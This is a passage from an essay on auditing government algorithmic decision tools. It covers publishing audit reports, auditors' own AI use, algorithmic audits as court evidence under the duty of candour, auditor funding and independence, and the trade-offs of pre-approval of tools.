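Audit findings have little effect if they aren't published. In the 2023 survey, 14% of audit institutions had no freedom to publish their reports, and the average share of reports published across institutions had dropped from 77% to 69% in three years. Auditors should also do more to follow up than ask whether an agency accepted a recommendation. If an auditor found that reviewers caught 20% of errors, for example, it should repeat the test.

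The same rules should apply when auditors use AI. Laux would require them to disclose that use, along with their methods and data. Disclosure alone wouldn't show the public whether auditors over-rely on a tool. To test for this, Brazil's audit court could mix contracts that its tool Alice hasn't flagged into its auditors' work and see whether they find the irregularities that Alice missed.

Rotation is easy to arrange for private auditors, but a country has only one supreme audit institution. The Mexico Declaration also protects the jobs of its leaders, so that a government can't dismiss them for an unwelcome report. A review by another country's audit office would suit these conditions better than rotation. The reviewers would have the right expertise and no stake in the local government, though they might be lenient if they expected the same colleagues to review them next.

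### Audits as evidence in court

English courts could use an audit to look at more than the single decision in front of them. Government already owes the court a duty of candour, which judges have called "very high". Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose that, in cases about automated decisions, this duty should cover the results of an algorithmic audit. Expert evidence would help the judge interpret those results.

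They define an audit broadly, to include how an organisation manages and uses the system as well as the code and data. They think courts have shown that they can handle such material, citing the *Bridges* case about police facial recognition in South Wales and the High Court's 2019 judgment on the Horizon software.

Suppose a claimant says that an official at the invented agency never opened her payslip. The court would normally see her file and the official's one-line reason. An audit would also show the court that officials there miss most seeded errors and leave most payslips unopened. This wouldn't prove what happened in her case, but it would give the judge good reason to ask the agency for its log of when the official opened the file.

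Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards expect that agencies will sometimes resist disclosure by arguing that it would endanger national security, damage an investigation or help people cheat the system. The exact scope of the duty of candour is also unsettled.

An agency also can't disclose an audit it never commissioned. If bad results might help claimants win, a cautious agency could decide not to test its reviewers. The proposal therefore works best alongside a separate duty to run regular tests. An agency with no results to disclose would then have to explain to the court why it had broken that duty.

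The table separates existing rules from proposals. A rule marked as law may apply in only one country or city.

| Duty | What exists now | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose tools | Law: Australian rules on publishing operational information. Guidance: OAIC's recommendations on ADM | A full register with a confidential part for auditors |
| Justify tools before use | Law: some assessments of accuracy and fairness, and council approval of surveillance technology in Cambridge | Evidence that human review works |
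| Keep records | Law: the GDPR's general duty to demonstrate compliance | A record of the output, reason and evidence opened in every case |
| Test reviewers | Guidance: British advice to review algorithms periodically | Regular tests of the reviewers themselves |
| Suspend failing tools | Law: courts can set aside unlawful decisions | Suspension when reviewers fail a test |
| Give auditors access, staff and freedom to publish | Professional standard: the Mexico Declaration. Law: varies by country | Equal access to contractors and a power to plant test cases |
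| Control the auditors | Professional standard: the Mexico Declaration protects their independence | A duty to verify key claims, disclosure of their own AI and outside review |
| Inform the courts | Law: the British duty of candour | Disclosure of algorithmic audits |

### When an audit only reassures

An audit can become a routine that reassures people without revealing anything. The invented agency could commission a yearly audit that correctly confirmed it had a register, a training course and a named reviewer for every flag, and still issue incorrect debts to 800 people. The agency would then be worse to deal with than before, because it could answer complaints by pointing to the audit.

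Terzis and colleagues see this risk in the new laws on online platforms, which require companies to assess the risks of their algorithms but don't specify how. They warn that established audit firms may standardise the work until it falls short of its original ambition, and that several layers of subcontractors and tight deadlines could weaken it further. They are writing about companies rather than government, but a public agency that hired the same firms could get the same kind of audit.

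The best response is to require auditors to report results that matter to claimants, such as how many wrong debts reviewers miss. That number is harder to produce through perfunctory checks. But an agency could still improve its score by training officials to spot only the errors that auditors plant to test them. The auditor would have to keep changing the test, which would make results harder to compare from year to year.

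### Who pays the auditor

Auditors may go easy on organisations that control their income. OECD/IDI report that 74% of audit institutions must submit their budgets through the finance ministry, which they also audit, and only 20% submit them directly to the legislature. In the same survey, 44% reported interference in their budgets, including cuts and delays. Private auditors depend on their clients even more directly, because they hope for repeat business.

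Parliament could set the audit office's budget itself and pay for audits of government algorithms from a separate fund. That would remove the most obvious pressure on auditors, but the law can't remove every pressure. An auditor with strong legal powers might still hesitate to use them against a popular minister. OECD/IDI asked 50 audit institutions what interfered with their independence, and 43% of the factors they named were informal, such as political pressure and working relationships. Informal factors also made up 58% of those that strengthened their independence.

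### The cost of delay

Green's two stages would take time. If clerks get 1,000 debts wrong each year and a good tool would get 400 wrong, a six-month approval process would allow 300 extra wrong debts. If a bad tool would get 1,500 wrong each year and stay in use for five years, stopping it would prevent 2,500 wrong debts. A process that always stopped bad tools would therefore prevent more wrong debts than it allowed if at least one proposed tool in nine was bad.

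Nobody knows the real proportion. Green limits the burden by applying his process only to high-stakes decisions, but somebody has to decide what counts as high-stakes, and agencies have an incentive to classify few decisions that way. For example, Robodebt's division by 26 might have looked too simple to need approval.

An agency could also run a new tool in the background while waiting for approval. Officials would decide cases as before, and the agency would compare their decisions with the tool's. This would produce useful evidence about the tool, but not about how officials behave once they can see its output.

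### Auditors who help to design the system

An audit office that approves a tool or designs the reviewers' test may later have to criticise its own work. OECD/IDI describe a version of this problem in countries where the government's accounting and internal controls are weak. Auditors there risk taking on management tasks, which makes it unclear who runs the system and who checks it.

The usual solution is to keep the agency's job separate from the auditor's. The agency would design its process, run its own yearly tests and answer for the results, and the auditor would repeat some of the tests with different errors. Auditors could still publish general advice, as several European audit offices did with their catalogue of questions on machine learning.

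But strict separation also has a drawback, because an auditor who noticed before launch that a tool counted redundancy pay as wages could hardly justify waiting a year to report it. The auditor could publish a warning and leave the agency to find a solution, which would protect claimants without involving the auditor in the tool's design. If the agency then copied its solution from the warning, a different audit team should judge whether it worked, though a small audit office might not have a second team.
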